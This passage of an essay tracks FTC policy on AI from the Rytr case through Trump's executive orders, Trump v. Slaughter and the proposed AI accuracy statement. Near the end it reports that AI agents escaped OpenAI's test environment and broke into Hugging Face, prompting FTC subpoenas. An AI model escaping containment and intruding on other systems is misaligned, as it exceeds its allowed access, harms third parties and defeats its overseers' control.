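Ferguson and Holyoak each dissented and joined the other's statement. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the deception charge, which rested on the "means and instrumentalities" theory. The theory dates from a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that sold falsely labelled clothing to shops, which passed the labels on to customers. Ferguson argued that the FTC had since used it against products that were inherently deceptive or had no honest use, and against people who supplied false marketing claims for others to repeat. Rytr's tool could draft an honest review as well as a false one. He wrote that under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils and word processors would also be breaking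 the law.

Ferguson accepted that a supplier of a product with honest uses could be liable, but only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the product to deceive. The FTC had included the same requirement in its impersonation proposal in February. He also argued that punishing a company for offering a writing tool threatened free speech.

Holyoak concentrated on the unfairness charge, which requires a likely and substantial injury that benefits do not outweigh. The complaint did not identify any review generated by Rytr that someone had posted. She thought it ignored the value of a first draft that an honest customer could correct. She also objected that the settlement banned Rytr from offering any review-writing service, and pointed out that subscribers paid for unlimited use of every function, which weakens the claim that Rytr designed its unlimited plan for fake reviews.

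The disagreement is mainly about whether the tool had a legitimate use. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the case if the tool had none. The usage figures make abuse by some subscribers very likely, but they do not show that honest users were rary, or that Rytr knew what the heaviest users were doing. On the evidence in the complaint, the dissenters had the better argument about Rytr's liability, even if many of the reviews were fake.

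They did not oppose enforcing ordinary consumer law against AI companies. Ferguson supported the DoNotPay settlement on the same day because the company had allegedly deceived its own customers. In the Rytr case, he objected that Congress had not given the FTC "the power to regulate AI" and that the agency should not stretch Section 5 to do so.

Rytr settled, and the FTC issued the final order in December 2024 (DataGuidance, 2024) but later set it aside. This case also has only a weak link to Biden's executive order. FTC file numbers normally begin with the fiscal year, so Rytr's, 232 3052, suggests that staff opened the matter by September 2023, before Biden signed the executive order.

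## The revocation of the order and what became of the FTC's work

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and made Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters in the Rytr case, chair of the FTC. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which began a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order.

These events fell within four days but had different effects. The revocation withdrew a request, and the review covered only actions connected with that request. The change of chair mattered most, because Ferguson could alter the FTC's approach to any subject, whether or not Biden had mentioned it.

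### What revocation could undo

Revoking Biden's order did not reduce the FTC's powers, because the order had not given it any. The FTC had written its rules on impersonation and fake reviews under section 18 of the FTC Act, obtained its consent orders under section 5 and carried out the AI partnerships study under section 6(b). Those provisions stayed in force, as did the rules and consent orders based on them. The study was already finished. The November 2023 resolution that made AI investigations easier had its own ten-year term.

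The FTC itself had to act to undo any of this. Repealing a consumer protection rule generally takes another rulemaking, but cancelling a consent order is easier. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that the FTC's Rule 3.72(b) lets the commissioners reopen an order when the public interest, or a change in the facts or the law, warrants it.

The revocation ended Biden's request to the FTC and removed the basis for the White House AI Council. But the request had no deadline, so the agency had no unfinished task.

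### The review of actions taken "pursuant to" the order

Section 5 of Executive Order 14179, which is unrelated to Section 5 of the FTC Act, required the review. DiResta (2026) reports in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that agencies had to review actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, rescind or revise any that conflicted with the new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

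The review therefore covered an FTC action only if the agency had taken it pursuant to Biden's order, and very little of the FTC's work was done that way. An agency normally acts "pursuant to" an order when it relies on the order for authority or carries out an instruction in it. Biden's order gave the FTC neither, and the agency had based its AI cases and rules on its own statute.

In its progress reports, the White House credited the order with two FTC proposals, one on children's online privacy and one on AI impersonation. An official who wanted a wider review could have cited those reports, but the argument would have been weak because both proposals grew out of earlier work. The FTC's 2024 plan for its own use of AI placed no burden on any AI company. It was more open to review than the proposals, though, because the agency wrote it to comply with M-24-10, which resulted from Biden's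 order.

### The AI Action Plan and the end of the Rytr order

Trump had also asked for an AI action plan within 180 days, and the White House released it in July 2025. It contained a much broader instruction to the FTC. In a passage that DiResta quotes, the White House called for a review of all FTC investigations "commenced under the previous administration" to make sure that they did not rest on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC was also to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or set aside any that imposed such a burden.

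This wording avoided the difficulty with "pursuant to" because it covered investigations begun while Biden was president, whether or not they were connected to his order. It covered final orders regardless of when they were issued.

The FTC reopened the Rytr consent order and set it aside on 22 December 2025, with Rytr's agreement. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action to implement the plan. At the time, the FTC had only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

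The commissioners' main reason was that the 2024 complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5. As DiResta explains, they found no allegation that Rytr had created deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that it knew or had reason to know that customers would use the tool to break the law. They concluded that the consent order burdened innovation without benefiting the public. They relied on Ferguson's dissent, in which he wrote that a tool should not be illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

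The legal reason would have been enough without the action plan, and it is persuasive for the same reasons as the dissent. The claim that the order had no public benefit is easier to dispute, because the order had kept one supplier from selling a tool that some subscribers had very likely abused.

The way the FTC reversed itself also invites criticism. The reasons DiResta reports include no new facts about Rytr. A different set of commissioners read the same complaint differently a year after the settlement became final. Companies that settle with the FTC and consumers may reasonably wonder how long a settlement will last.

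FTC staff appear to have opened the Rytr matter before Biden signed his order, so none of this reversed anything the order had caused. The FTC's rule against fake reviews remained in effect, so businesses that bought or posted them still risked penalties.

### Work that continued

When the FTC set the Rytr order aside, it promised to keep pursuing those who "use AI to violate the law" or deceive consumers about what their AI can do, as Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* notes. DiResta calls this a "dual approach", with less enforcement against AI tools themselves and continued enforcement against false claims about them.

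The FBA Machine case shows the continuity best, because the FTC brought it under Khan, as part of Operation AI Comply, and settled it under Ferguson. The FTC alleged that the company and its owner defrauded customers of more than $15 million. The proposed settlement permanently bans them from selling business opportunities and includes a $15.7 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because the defendants could not pay.

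DiResta describes several newer cases of the same kind:

- Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged that the company advertised it as suitable for many kinds of writing, although its developers had mainly trained the underlying model to classify academic work.
- Air AI allegedly misled small businesses about what they could earn with its products and whether they could get refunds. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment.
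- A media conglomerate and two smaller firms sold a service called "Active Listening", which they said used AI to target advertisements based on conversations picked up by people's devices. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to anyone. The firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup.

In all three cases the FTC objected to what the sellers told customers, which is ordinary Section 5 enforcement. The agency also kept using its power to study markets. In September 2025 it sent 6(b) orders to seven companies about companion chatbots.

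The impersonation rule stayed in force as well, and neither the revocation nor the action plan changed its text.

The FTC also kept a plan for its own use of AI. OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 in 2025, and the FTC reissued its plan that September to comply with the new memorandum. The plan's web page now refers to "super intelligence (SI)" instead of AI and lists a "Chief SI Officer". The new terms come from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

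### From "encouraged" to "shall"

The definitions in Biden's order excluded independent regulatory agencies from its commands, and the order only encouraged the FTC to consider acting. Trump began giving independent agencies instructions within a month of taking office. Executive Order 14215, of 18 February 2025, required them to send significant draft rules to the White House for review before publishing them. It also barred federal employees from advancing, as the government's position, a view of the law that contradicts the president's or the Attorney General's. The order made an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

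In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance, the kind of cause the FTC Act required. He wrote in the termination letters that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. Both sued, but Bedoya later withdrew from the case to look for other work.

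A federal judge ruled for Slaughter in July 2025, and the appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. Both courts had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let Congress limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. In September the Supreme Court let Trump keep Slaughter out of office while it considered whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

It did so on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove any officer who exercises it. The majority considered the FTC to be exercising executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases internally and sues in federal court.

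Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, argued that the decision upset a practice dating to 1887, when the first modern independent agency was created. She also objected that the majority had not justified sparing the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate decision that day. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given such agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress could take some of that power back, but Gorsuch noted that it would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

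The decision removed the main reason for Biden's soft wording. A president can now dismiss a commissioner who ignores a request, which the Congressional Research Service calls "a powerful tool to impose policy priorities". But the decision did not add to the FTC's powers. A president who wants a consumer protection rule on AI can replace commissioners who refuse to propose one, but their successors must still follow the section 18 procedure and defend the rule in court.

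### The proposed policy statement on AI accuracy

On 11 December 2025, before the Supreme Court had ruled, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the FTC chairman to issue a policy statement on how Section 5 applies to AI. The statement had to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) gives the deadline as 90 days.

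The FTC's policy statement was due in March 2026. That month, the think tank TechFreedom urged the agency to take public comments before issuing it. Its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) warned that Trump expected states to drop their laws or not pass new ones in response to a mere policy statement. On 1 July, almost four months late, the FTC's two commissioners published a proposal and asked for comments by 31 July.

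The FTC's press release cited Trump's executive order, and Ferguson said the final policy would advance the president's goal of American dominance in AI. The FTC did not similarly acknowledge the president's role when it took its main AI actions under Biden.

The proposal starts from how companies advertise AI. As DiResta summarises the argument, companies sell their systems as tools designed to give the best possible answer, so customers reasonably expect truthful and accurate output. An unintentional error does not by itself break the law, but a company may deceive its customers if it secretly steers the output towards another goal, such as an ideological one. It can avoid deceiving them by clearly disclosing what the system is designed to do, but a line in the terms of service is not enough.

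The most contested step concerns state law. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that steering can be deceptive even when a company does it "in an effort to comply with state laws". It concludes that federal law overrides state law to the extent that they conflict. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which tried to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI output that could lead to decisions disfavouring particular groups.

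That example was out of date by the time the commissioners used it. They describe the Colorado law as "recently revised", and *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the state had already repealed the original regulations.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by making the agency an "arbiter" of which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also objected that the proposal was so vague that officials could use it to put improper pressure on AI developers. The privacy group EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC had not shown how a company deceives anyone by obeying a state law. Both groups said the agency had no authority to override state laws.

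The FTC's strongest point is that Section 5 applies to a company that lies about what its AI is designed to do, the same basis on which Ferguson supported the DoNotPay settlement. The argument that Section 5 therefore overrides state law is much weaker. If, under the proposal, a company can avoid deceiving customers by clearly disclosing how it adjusts its output, it can usually obey both state law and Section 5, which leaves little conflict for federal law to resolve. The proposal is also in tension with Ferguson's complaint in the Rytr case that Congress had not given the FTC the power to regulate AI.

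The statement would have limited legal force even in final form. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, and that a court would have to decide whether Section 5 overrides a particular state law. Noah Kenney, a consultant who submitted comments to the FTC, told News From The States that its real effect would be "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". On 19 August 2026, after comments had closed, DiResta still described the statement as a proposal. A web search found no final version.

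### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 the FTC also began its most direct inquiry into leading AI developers since the partnerships study. That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

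An FTC spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic about possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the demands were each more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC planned to make senior executives testify. The subpoenas are civil investigative demands, which the commissioners had made easier to use in AI investigations in November 2023.

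Ferguson's reasoning is close to Khan's view that AI is not exempt from existing law. At a September 2026 event described in Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson said it was too early for new AI laws and that companies should answer for what their agents do. He compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree to limit development.

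Ferguson is much closer to the White House than Khan was under Biden's order, which made her participation in the AI Council optional. On 4 October 2026 Trump named him one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that must report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has no statutory authority and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its job includes coordinating with AI companies, two of which Ferguson is investigating (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

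The FTC opened the investigation before Trump named the task force's leaders, so Ferguson's new post cannot explain why it began. The post could still affect how the investigation ends, because the official in charge now also works on AI policy for a president who can dismiss him at will.
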